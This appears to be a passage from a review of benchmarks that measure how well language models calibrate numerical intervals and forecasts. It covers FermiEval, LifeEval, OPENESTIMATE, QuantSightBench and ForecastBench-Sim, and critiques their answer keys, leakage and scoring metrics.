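Epstein and colleagues built their test, FermiEval, from Fermi questions, which ask for an order of magnitude that has to be worked out from rough assumptions. The questions come from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and each answer is a whole power of ten. For example, the key gives the force on a tennis ball served at 120 miles per hour as 10³ newtons. They used 500 questions to fit corrections and another 500 for testing. Three small commercial models gave intervals at nominal levels from 90% to 99.8%: GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model from xAI. (The list of models has Grok-3-mini, but the table of scores has Grok-4-fast.)

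On average, the nominal 99% intervals contained only about 65% of the answers. Coverage barely changed with the requested confidence level. For GPT-4o mini, it was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Intervals based on the same model's token probabilities did better.

Many of the misses were large. At the 99% level, the interval score adds 200 for each unit by which an interval misses the true value, and GPT-4o mini's average score was 237.6. The units are presumably powers of ten, as in the model's replies. In that case, the misses must have averaged more than three powers of ten, or a factor of a thousand, even if the intervals spanned ten powers of ten on average. A few extreme misses may account for much of that average.

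Some misses come from errors in the answer key. Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres, and about 2,750 pennies fit on a square metre, so covering the state would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ pennies. The key gives 10¹³, so a model that calculated correctly and answered 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ would be scored as a miss. Other answers in the key depend on an assumption. For example, the average force of a racket on a tennis ball is about 620 newtons if they touch for 5 milliseconds, which rounds to 10³, but 310 newtons if they touch for 10 milliseconds, which rounds to 10². Wrong answers in the key lower coverage at every confidence level, so coverage also appears to rise less as the confidence level rises. Epstein and colleagues filtered the answers by size but report no check of their accuracy.

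Bahaj and colleagues found the same flat coverage with a wider range of levels and a different kind of question. They used 3,262 questions about companies' financial reports, 2,058 from medical exams and 1,606 from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The table gives the coverage of the intervals from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini:

| Questions | Model | 95% intervals | 80% intervals | 60% intervals |
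|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Finance | GPT-4o mini | 21% | 18% | 17% |
| Medicine | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Medicine | GPT-4o mini | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| MMLU | GPT-4o mini | 67% | 68% | 69% |

If a model ignores the requested confidence level, whether it looks overconfident depends on which level the evaluator chooses. On the medical questions, GPT-4o mini was badly overconfident at the 95% level and perfectly calibrated at 60%. On MMLU, it was underconfident at 60%. Reasoning step by step first raised its coverage to about 80% at every level, which made it even more underconfident at 60%. FermiEval used only levels of 90% and above, where coverage this low always looks like overconfidence.

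The intervals' widths varied with difficulty. Relative to the size of the numbers, the intervals were widest for finance, where coverage was lowest, and narrowest for MMLU. The models therefore seem to have had some information about their uncertainty, but they didn't use it to produce an interval at a given confidence level.

The finance results probably exaggerate the problem. The questions are about figures in a particular company's report, but the published prompt template has no place for the report. The prompt, as printed, also gives the wrong formula for the probability in each tail. For a 90% interval, this should be (100 − 90)/2 = 5%, but the printed formula is 100 − 90/2, which gives 55%. If the models received that wording, it is less surprising that coverage barely changed with the requested confidence level. But coverage changed just as little on FermiEval, whose prompt has no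 such mistake.

Bahaj and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini revise its answers. They showed the model three of its earlier intervals for a question, presented as the answers of a group of people, and asked it to choose the most likely one and then propose a new interval. On MMLU, average coverage over all levels was 68.0% for the original intervals, 67.5% for the chosen ones and 58.9% for the new ones. On the medical questions, it was 60.3%, 60.6% and 51.0%. Asking for the most likely answer may have encouraged the model to narrow its intervals. Without interval scores, we can't tell whether the new intervals were narrow enough to make up for some of the lost coverage.

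### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage with a hypothesis they call the perception tunnel. Suppose the evidence available to the model supports a distribution F. Under this hypothesis, each answer is based on only a slice of F containing a share β of the probability, as if that slice were the whole distribution. The slice starts at a random quantile level I, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 − β.

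The predicted coverage follows in two steps. For an interval with nominal level 1 − α, the model states the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the slice. In the full distribution, their levels are

F(L) = I + βα/2 and F(U) = I + β(1 − α/2).

The interval therefore contains F(U) − F(L) = β(1 − α) of the probability. (One formula in the paper divides by β instead of multiplying, which seems to be a misprint.) If the true values follow F, coverage is also β(1 − α), so it cannot exceed β at any requested level.

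For GPT-4o mini on FermiEval, the best fit is a β of about 0.65. The table compares this with a simpler explanation, that the model gives the same interval whatever the level:

| Nominal level | Observed coverage | Perception tunnel | Same interval every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 62% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 65% | 62% |

With 500 questions, each observed figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The simpler explanation fits slightly better, but these three levels are too close together to show which of the two explanations is right.

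Bahaj and colleagues also tested the same model at lower confidence levels, and their results count against the tunnel hypothesis. On MMLU, the model's 95% intervals contained the answer 67% of the time, which implies a β of 0.71 and predicts 42% coverage at the 60% level. The observed coverage at that level was 69%, which would require a β above 1. The model must have known some of the answers, and an interval around a known answer contains it at any level. But coverage on the remaining questions should still have risen with the level, unless β was close to zero.

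If the hypothesis were true, it would offer a way to recover the correct quantiles. F(L) is spread evenly from βα/2 to 1 − β + βα/2, so its α/2 quantile is

βα/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2.

An evaluator could therefore ask for a 90% interval 100 times, then take roughly the fifth-lowest lower bound as an estimate of F's 0.05 quantile and roughly the fifth-highest upper bound as an estimate of its 0.95 quantile. The method doesn't require knowing β, because a narrower slice also varies more in position from one response to the next, and the two effects cancel exactly.

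Epstein and colleagues prove this result but did not test it on data. Bahaj and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because they also combined three of GPT-4o mini's intervals for each question into one that ran from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. Under the hypothesis, the highest and lowest of three random starting points are (1 − β)/2 apart on average, and coverage should increase by that amount. At the 95% level, the predicted and observed figures are:

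| Questions | One interval | Three combined, predicted | Three combined, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 21% | 60% | 36% |
| Medicine | 60% | 79% | 71% |
| MMLU | 67% | 82% | 76% |

Combining the intervals helped less than predicted, so the model's answers to the same question were more alike than the hypothesis assumes. On questions like these, the range between the outer quantiles of its repeated answers would probably still be too narrow.

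### Statistics that nobody has published

OPENESTIMATE deals with memorisation more directly. Renda and colleagues took an American health survey, a database of company finances and a set of job advertisements, and calculated averages for subgroups defined by up to three random conditions. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury is within a certain range. This figure has probably never been published, but a model can estimate it from what it has learned about weight and diabetes. The test has 178 such statistics: 74 on health, 61 on finance and 43 on jobs.

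They compared each model's distribution with one that a simple statistical method produced using only data from five randomly chosen members of the subgroup. The table shows the model's average CRPS divided by the method's, so values above 1 mean that the model did worse than the method.

| Model | Finance | Health | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
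| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |

The three columns are hard to compare because five observations give a more accurate estimate in some subjects than in others. If salaries in a group have a standard deviation of 30% of the average, the mean of five has a standard error of 13%. If company funding has a standard deviation of three times the average, the standard error is 134%. A model with quite poor estimates can therefore match the statistical method on finance, while one with fairly good estimates can lose to it on jobs. Within a column, quantities with large numerical values dominate the average because Renda and colleagues averaged the scores before dividing.

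The distributions were still useful when combined with data. Adding o4-mini's distribution to five observations gave a better estimate than the observations alone for about 70% of the statistics in each subject. With 30 observations, the figure for health fell to 50%, so the model no longer helped there.

Renda and colleagues use the CRPS as their main measure of calibration, although it also rewards sharpness. A perfectly calibrated model would have the same CRPS ratio as o4-mini on jobs if the statistical method were also perfectly calibrated, both gave normal distributions, and the model's standard deviations were 2.42 times as large as the method's.

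Their other results show that the CRPS ratio can mislead when it is read as a measure of calibration. They measured how many standard deviations separated the true values from the means of the models' distributions, and found overconfidence in finance and health but underconfidence in jobs. In finance, even for the best models, a range had to extend three standard deviations either side of the mean to include 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated normal distribution. Yet the CRPS ratio is close to 1 in finance and highest in jobs, which would suggest that the models were best calibrated in finance.

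The quartile counts are more direct evidence. For every model, more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of its distributions, a sign of overestimation. In finance, too many also fell in the highest quarter. But these counts are imprecise because there were so few questions. For the 43 job statistics, a calibrated model could easily have anything from 12% to 38% of the true values in its lowest quarter.

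The questions are also related. The jobs set contains only one statistic without conditions, an average salary, so the other 42 are probably average salaries for particular groups of jobs. A model that overestimates the general level of pay in these advertisements would tend to overestimate all of these averages, so the result for jobs may reflect one mistake repeated many times.

The prompt's format, the system prompt, the temperature and the amount of reasoning all made little difference. A wider distribution indicated a larger error on the health questions, but not reliably in the other two subjects.

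### Questions with a known probability

Coverage is always subject to chance, because each interval either contains the true value or doesn't. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with LifeEval, which has 808 questions about ages at death. A typical question describes an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the true age. Other questions vary the sex, the age reached, or the margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years).

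The question fixes the interval's width and the model supplies the probability, which is the reverse of asking for a 90% interval. If the model guesses 78 and the margin is 5 years, the correct probability is the chance of dying at an age from 73 to 83. The US Social Security Administration's life tables give the chance of dying at each age for people who reach it. Multiplying that by the chance of reaching that age, and adding the products for ages 73 to 83, gives the correct probability without waiting for outcomes.

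The 11 models' confidence changed too little with the margin. With a margin of 1 year, they gave an average probability of 34.2% when the correct figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they gave 80.5% when the correct figure was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones.

No single normal distribution fits these averages. A 34.2% chance of being within 1 year (three possible ages) requires a standard deviation of about 3.4 years, while an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years requires about 16. The correct probabilities both correspond to about 12 years. The comparison is rough, because the figures average over people of different ages and lifespans aren't normally distributed. But it suggests that the models didn't work out their probabilities from one consistent distribution, so we can't describe their uncertainty simply as too narrow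 or too wide.

The averages also conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Average stated probability | Average correct probability | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.09 |
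| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 |

The last column gives a regression slope, which is about 1 for a model that makes good guesses but gives the same probability regardless of difficulty, and 0 for one whose probability falls by the right amount as questions get harder. Claude Haiku 3 hardly adjusted its confidence for difficulty. The last four models in the table, which Michael and colleagues class as reasoning models, adjusted theirs almost correctly.

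Some of these models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers. On the 692 questions where Claude Sonnet 3.7's reasoning showed no sign of memorisation, its average probability was 52.7% and the correct average was 54.3%. A model can therefore be well calibrated on this test without having memorised the tables.

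The "correct" probabilities from the tables also assume that death rates stay at their 2022 levels throughout a person's life, but someone who is 25 now will live through several decades of changing medicine. A model that allowed for this would be slightly less accurate on the test.

### Newer models

These four tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have similar problems on related tasks, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. In *CausalDS*, where agents estimate the effect of one variable on another from data files, the overconfident models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In about three quarters of the misses, the interval was in the right place but too narrow.

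Results varied more when models relied on prior knowledge without data. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), models stated distributions for the coefficients of regressions on standard datasets. Claude's 95% intervals contained all 10 coefficients for a diabetes dataset but only 4 of 10 for "bcancer". Across four datasets, Claude's intervals contained 25 of 34 coefficients, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's contained 17. Some of the misses may have occurred because the models estimated a variable's overall relationship with the outcome, which can differ greatly from its effect when the other variables stay fixed, the quantity a regression coefficient describes.

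Even wide ranges can miss the true value. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models predicted how well various algorithms would perform. GPT-5's ranges contained 15.4% of the true values and Gemini 3's contained 13.0%, while randomly chosen ranges contained 36.5%. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the algorithms' own confidence intervals, which reflect the noise in the algorithms' results, but were still too narrow for the models' errors.

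Models can give accurate central estimates but poorly calibrated ranges. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked panels of simulated experts to estimate success rates on cybersecurity tasks. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates, but the panels' plausibility ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test on forecasts of future quantities, the best coverage of 90% intervals was 79.1%.

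### The same errors in people

People make similar mistakes. Their 90% intervals typically contain the true value 40% to 60% of the time, and their intervals are about as wide when an experimenter asks for 50% as when the experimenter asks for 99%. Yet when people estimate how many of their 90% intervals are correct, they say about six in ten, so they seem to know that the intervals are too narrow for 90%.

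One explanation is that the interval format encourages narrow answers. In ordinary conversation, a useful range has to be informative as well as correct. Someone who expects to arrive for dinner at about half past five would not say "between five and eight", even if they needed a range that wide to be 90% sure. Yaniv and Foster described this trade-off between accuracy and informativeness in 1995. On this account, people asked for a 90% interval give a range that would be useful in conversation and pay little attention to the percentage.

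The trade-off should matter less if the experimenter asks for each bound separately. When someone is asked for a number they are 95% sure lies below a country's population, "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million". In one experiment with 80% intervals, coverage was 39% when people gave a range and 57% when they gave the two bounds separately. Asking for separate bounds therefore removed less than half of the 41-point shortfall.

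Language models might have learned the same habit from human writing, where ranges are usually meant to be informative. The results partly fit this explanation. When models were asked for intervals at high confidence levels, they were overconfident almost everywhere. In LifeEval, where they gave probabilities, they were underconfident on easy questions, and the reasoning models had very little overall bias. In OPENESTIMATE, where they gave whole distributions, they were underconfident in one subject out of three. But these tests also used different models and questions. And in Bahaj and colleagues' test, the models did not adjust their intervals to the confidence level, even though the prompt defined the lower and upper bounds separately.

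Michael and colleagues favour another explanation for the pattern in LifeEval. If confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as questions get harder. This alone produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, in both people and models. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by asking one model for 90% intervals and then, in new conversations, for the probability that the true value lies within those bounds. If the format explains the pattern, the model should give its own 90% intervals a probability well below 90%, as people do.

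## Tests on forecasts of future quantities

A model can't have memorised next year's inflation rate, so questions about the future avoid the main weakness of tests on known facts. But an evaluator has to wait for the outcomes, and one surprise, such as a new tariff, can push many of them in the same direction.

To avoid waiting for outcomes, evaluators often ask about events that happened after the model's training data end. The model may still have seen the outcome, a problem called *leakage*. Its training data may extend later than its developer reports, or a search may return an article with the answer. Leakage makes narrow intervals look justified. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested for leakage using 120 weekly series of Google search interest. The errors of Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were about 15% and 12% larger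 after June 2024, when those models' training data end, than before. The errors of two models trained only on time series rose by less than 2%, so the later period was barely harder to predict.

### Intervals for events in the news

QuantSightBench (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions that an automated pipeline generated from news articles. The outcomes occurred between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models' training data came from before September 2025. In the main setting, a model could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before giving a median and a 90% interval.

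Coverage was 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.4% for Grok 4 and 75.3% for GPT-5.4, but only about 62% for the open-weight models DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-4.7. Even if related questions doubled the standard error, Gemini's coverage would be more than four standard errors below 90%.

Some of the questions may not be forecasts. The paper prints three examples, and a model could have found all three answers in news from before September 2025. One asks how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments settled on $300 billion at the COP29 conference in November 2024. Another asks for the confirmed number of deaths in the crash of Air India Flight 171 by October 2025. The plane crashed in June 2025, and officials had put the toll at 260 by the end of that month. The third asks for the silver market's supply deficit in 2025 and gives the answer as 117.6 million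 ounces. That is the forecast that the Silver Institute, an industry association, published in April 2025, before anyone could know the actual deficit for the year.

Three examples are too few to show how common such questions are. But a model that finds the published figure can give a very narrow interval that still contains it, so these questions raise coverage. If they made up a fifth of the test and Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained all their answers, its coverage on the genuine forecasts would be about 74%.

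Across all models, coverage was about 86% on questions where the model did one round of searching and 65% where it did five. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to models searching more on hard questions, not to searching doing harm. Still, searching didn't always help. GPT-5.1's coverage was 74.6% when it could search and 76.0% to 78.4% when it had only a short background text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's coverage was 68.0% with searching and 69.9% to 72.7% without. The open-weight models gained the most from searching.

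Longer reasoning helped some models more than others. The table gives results with the background text only. The MLIS is the interval score on a logarithmic scale, and lower is better.

| Model | Coverage, low effort | Coverage, high effort | MLIS, low effort | MLIS, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 7.45 | 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 72.7% | 8.35 | 7.80 |
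| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | 65.0% | 8.62 | 8.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 76.0% | 7.43 | 7.42 |

GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, with a coverage of 78.4%, but chance alone could explain differences of that size.

Coverage and the MLIS sometimes rank models differently. With search, Claude Opus 4.6 had lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (73.6% against 75.3%) but a better MLIS (7.00 against 7.32). GPT-5.1 also had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a better MLIS. Most of each model's score comes from misses, where the true value fell outside the interval. If GPT-5.4's upper bounds were typically 2.7 times its lower bounds, the true values it missed must have been outside its intervals by a factor of about 3.6 on average. A few unit errors could account for part of that. Because misses contribute most of the score, a poor MLIS doesn't show that a model's intervals are wide, although Qin and Andriushchenko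 conclude this about Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its MLIS.

In the earlier tests on known facts, small models' intervals changed little with the requested confidence level. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro widened their intervals when the level rose from 80% to 90% and 95%, but not enough, so their coverage fell further short at higher levels. When the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2% and its MLIS worsened to 11.44.

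### Large numbers and hard questions

Coverage was lower for larger quantities. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of the true values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several models' intervals contained less than 50% of these largest values. Grouping questions by their outcomes exaggerates this decline. A quantity that turns out unexpectedly high is more likely to land in a higher group and to be above the model's interval, so even a calibrated forecaster would miss too often in the top group. Grouping by the model's median would avoid this problem. The MLIS was also worst for the largest quantities, at more than 10 for most models and 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro.

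Qin and Andriushchenko also report that every model widened its intervals when its estimates were less accurate. To compare questions on different scales, they divided both the interval's width and the error of its midpoint by the true value. Dividing both by the same number can create a relation where none exists. For an interval from 80 to 120, the relative width is 0.4 and the relative error is 0 if the true value is 100, but they are 4 and 9 if the true value is 10. The larger error goes with a larger relative width even though the interval is the same. Dividing the width by the model's median instead would give a fairer test of whether models widen their intervals on harder questions.

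### Growth that may break

Merrill and colleagues, of the Forecasting Research Institute, found that more capable models scored worse on series whose growth is faster than linear and may suddenly end. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and tested models from GPT-3.5 Turbo (114) to Claude Opus 4.6 (155). Each model gave five quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the researchers ranked the models by average CRPS. The table gives the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which is positive if more capable models forecast better.

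| Series | Forecast horizon | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | 30 turns | 28 | +0.67 |
| Strategy game | 210 turns | 28 | −0.42 |
| Synthetic epidemics | 30 to 210 days | 27 | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with a crash | up to 210 steps | 30 | +0.61 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | 29 | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | 28 | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | 30 | −0.54 |
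| House prices in 19 US cities from 2005 | 36 months | 30 | −0.67 |
| Twelve episodes of hyperinflation | 12 to 48 months | 30 | −0.59 |
| Influenza, recent US data | | 27 | +0.14 |
| Influenza, 1919–1951 | | 7 | +0.22 |

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests language models' forecasts in Freeciv, an open-source game similar to *Civilization*. Computer players compete until turn 60, the language model reads a report on the state of the game and makes its forecasts, and the simulation then continues. The outcomes are available at once and can't be in any training data. All nine models in the main comparison could read current values from the report almost without error, so misreading did not explain their poor forecasts. On the longest horizons, about half of the outcomes for a civilisation's treasury fell below the model's 0.1 quantile, compared with the tenth expected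 from calibrated forecasts.

For a more controlled comparison, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics and showed the models the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers. Between 10 and 89 days later, an intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70% and cases fell. In a control with the same kind of crash after linear growth, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61 in the main text, although an appendix describes this control as null. More capable models also did better when the drop was permanent, with a correlation of +0.70. The crash alone therefore doesn't cause the reversal.

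The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series are weaker evidence about calibration, because Merrill and colleagues chose them knowing that the growth had ended. A forecaster who correctly gave growth a 20% chance of ending would score badly on a set in which it always ended. The measles data don't have this problem, because they include every combination of state and season with adequate records and a minimum number of cases (1,339 in all), however severe the outbreak.

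Influenza was a check on whether the effect occurs in all disease data. Its outbreaks grow less explosively, and neither dataset showed a reversal. With 27 models, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with true values from about −0.25 to +0.5, so a reversal as strong as the one for measles is unlikely, but a weaker one is possible.

### What the 0.9 quantile costs

The pinball loss shows where the bad scores come from. Suppose an outbreak has 1,000 new cases a day and the number doubles every 20 days. If growth continues, there will be 8,000 a day after 60 days. If it ends, suppose there will be 200. A cautious model gives 2,000 as its 0.9 quantile and a bolder one gives 8,000:

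| Outcome | Loss for a quantile of 2,000 | Loss for a quantile of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (growth continues) | 5,400 | 0 |
| 200 (growth ends) | 180 | 780 |

The bolder model has the lower expected loss if the chance of continued growth is more than 10%, as the definition of a 0.9 quantile requires. But if growth ends in every series, the cautious model has the lower loss on all of them.

The difference grows with the horizon. Cases that doubled every 20 days would reach about 1.4 million a day after 210 days. If a model gave this figure as its 0.9 quantile and the outcome were 200, its loss would be about 145,000. If cases had instead risen by 50 a day, extrapolation would give 11,500, and the loss for the same outcome would be about 1,100.

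Merrill and colleagues' results fit this account. In the game, on the four kinds of question where declines are common, the correlation between ability and accuracy for the 0.9 quantile alone fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns. For measles, it fell from +0.63 at 2 weeks to −0.44 at 16 weeks. The correlation for the 0.1 quantile changed much less.

A few absurd forecasts can dominate such averages. On measles, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 had average CRPS values above 100,000 cases across 1,339 series, while three Mistral models had values of about 400. The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Without the three Mistral models, the correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20. The game result depends less on the choice of models. The correlation stays negative when any one developer is left out, and it strengthens to −0.68 when only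 the most capable model from each of 16 release lines is kept.

Coverage figures from Merrill and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better calibrated in the upper tail by the usual measure, although the paper describes them as miscalibrating it. Averaged over models, only 61% of outcomes at the game's longest horizon were below the 0.9 quantile, and only 21% for measles at 16 weeks, so upper quantiles were usually too low. More capable models had wider distributions and higher upper quantiles, which brought this coverage closer to 90%, with correlations of +0.53 and +0.54. Their CRPS was worse because, on the series where the quantile was too high, it was often too high by an enormous amount. The worse CRPS is therefore a result about accuracy in the units of the series.

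### Why a yes/no score reverses the verdict

Merrill and colleagues also turned the game forecasts into answers to yes/no questions. For each quantity, they used the median outcome as a threshold and calculated the probability of exceeding it from the model's quantiles. The correlation with ability was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 when the same forecasts were scored with the CRPS.

The Brier penalty at a single threshold is at most 1, however extreme the model's quantiles are. Suppose the outcome is 200 cases and a model's 0.9 quantile is 1.4 million. At a threshold just below 1.4 million, the model gives about a 10% probability that cases will exceed the threshold, so the penalty is only about 0.01. The CRPS adds up the penalties at every threshold. Those between 200 and 1.4 million are each at least 0.01, so together they add at least about 14,000 to the score. A yes/no question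 about whether cases will exceed 1,500 would hardly distinguish this model from one with a 0.9 quantile of 8,000.

For measles, the reversal didn't depend on the choice of threshold. At 16 weeks, Merrill and colleagues tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. More capable models did better at all nine, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55. Their worse CRPS must therefore come almost entirely from thresholds above the 90th percentile, where evaluators seldom ask yes/no questions.

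### Model size, post-training and naming the subject

Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 because a general index of ability can't show which difference between models matters. The versions had 70 or 405 billion parameters, with or without instruction tuning. Each model continued a bare list of numbers ten times for each of 100 epidemics and 100 linear series without a crash, and these samples formed its forecast distributions. The table gives the CRPS for forecasts 210 steps ahead. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series.

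| Model | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Epidemics, median | Linear series, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 3,100 | 190 | 6.0 |
| 70B instruction-tuned | 1.1 million | 230 | 7.3 |
| 405B base | 67,000 | 680 | 5.8 |
| 405B instruction-tuned | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 23,000 | 5.8 |

Larger size and instruction tuning each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the combination was much worse than either alone. The four models were still similar at 16 steps ahead. Tuning multiplied the CRPS by at least ten on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and on 63% for the larger one. Part of this increase may come from giving the tuned models only numbers to continue, when they normally receive instructions in a chat format. Tuning also covers several kinds of training, so the comparison can't identify which is responsible.

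If the models extrapolated because they didn't know what the numbers were, naming the subject should help. For COVID-19, giving the country and starting date raised the correlation from about −0.5 to +0.39. Naming the subject also raised the correlation for house prices by 0.86, making it positive. For measles, adding one sentence to explain that the numbers described a communicable disease raised the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. A more general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" helped only with house prices.

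Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the hyperinflation result. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what had been happening in each country's economy, 46 of 48 answers identified the crisis. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", but still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times the eventual value.

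### A thousand replays of each future

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026), a larger version of the game benchmark, reported different results. It tested 24 models on Freeciv, the city simulator Micropolis and the disease simulator Starsim. Each simulation was run 1,000 times from the same starting point with different random numbers. This gave a close estimate of the distribution of outcomes, so the researchers could subtract the CRPS of a perfect forecast from each model's score and compare the models on the difference.

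On this measure, more capable models forecast numbers better in all three simulators. The correlations were +0.59 for Freeciv, +0.82 for Micropolis and +0.75 for epidemics without vaccination. In Freeciv, the correlation was positive at every horizon, including 150 turns ahead.

Several differences could explain why the reversal disappeared. The new Freeciv questions with numerical answers leave out the treasury, which had shown the strongest reversal in the first study. The epidemic reports include the disease parameters and cover regions of only 5,000 people, which limits how far a model can extrapolate. The set of models also changed. Lee and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, so the May result is best read as applying to particular series and prompts, not to growth in general.

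Models with better scores were not necessarily well calibrated. In Freeciv, the intervals from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile contained 22% to 77% of the replayed outcomes, compared with the 90% expected from a calibrated model. At 150 turns ahead, 55.8% of outcomes were above the 0.75 quantile, where a calibrated model would have 25%. In the historical measles data, the share above that quantile at 20 weeks was 82.3%, averaged over 28 models. Both results suggest that upper quantiles are usually too low.

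Replays don't remove the problem of related questions. The 300 numerical Freeciv questions came from only eight games, and a thousand continuations of one game still share its starting position. The replays also start from the simulator's complete state, while a model sees only a report, so no forecaster could match the replay distribution exactly. Missing information wasn't the only difficulty in the epidemic test, since a forecast calculated from the report alone with standard epidemic equations beat 17 of the 24 models. Lee and colleagues had set each model to the lowest reasoning effort it allowed, which may have disadvantaged the models in a task that rewards calculation.

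### Better on news, worse on explosive growth

QuantSightBench found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors. This is consistent with the May study's findings on coverage, despite an apparent conflict between the two. In the game and measles data, more capable models also had wider distributions and better-calibrated upper quantiles.

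The MLIS and an unscaled CRPS differ mainly in how heavily they penalise a very high upper bound. Suppose the true value is 1,000 and the model's upper bound is a million. On the MLIS's logarithmic scale, the distance between the two values adds 6.9 to the score, as much as missing the true value by a factor of 1.41. In ordinary units, a 0.9 quantile of a million has a pinball loss of 99,900, which can exceed the combined loss from hundreds of good forecasts. The MLIS therefore mainly penalises intervals that are too narrow, while an unscaled CRPS mainly penalises extreme extrapolation.

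The tasks also differ. Few quantities in the news can grow a thousandfold within months. The models in QuantSightBench had a description of each question and could search for more information, while in most of the growth tests the models were given only numbers. Scoring the growth series on a logarithmic scale would show how much of the reversal depends on the scale used.

### Time series with text

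Other tests give a model a numerical history and relevant text, and score repeated samples instead of stated quantiles. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes and uses one such test, Context is Key. It has 71 tasks in which the text contains information that the numbers lack, such as a limit that the series can't exceed. The forecaster produces 25 possible continuations of the series. The score is a version of the CRPS that gives more weight to the part of the series affected by the text and adds a penalty for breaking stated limits.

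Liu and colleagues argue that such tests overstate how well language models forecast, because the text is often close to an instruction for calculating the answer. Their benchmark, TimesX, pairs 190 real series of search interest, commodity prices and exchange rates with written descriptions of news events, holidays and related series. The language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 all had a lower CRPS than forecasting models that used only numbers.

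The language models' advantage was less clear for point forecasts. GPT-4o's error was 0.643 times that of a simple seasonal forecast and Gemini's was 0.650 times, compared with 0.645 for TimesFM-2.5, the best numerical model. A lower CRPS with about the same point accuracy suggests that the language models described their uncertainty better, though not that they were calibrated. The text did improve Gemini's point forecasts, since its error rose to 0.787 when it had only a general description of each series.

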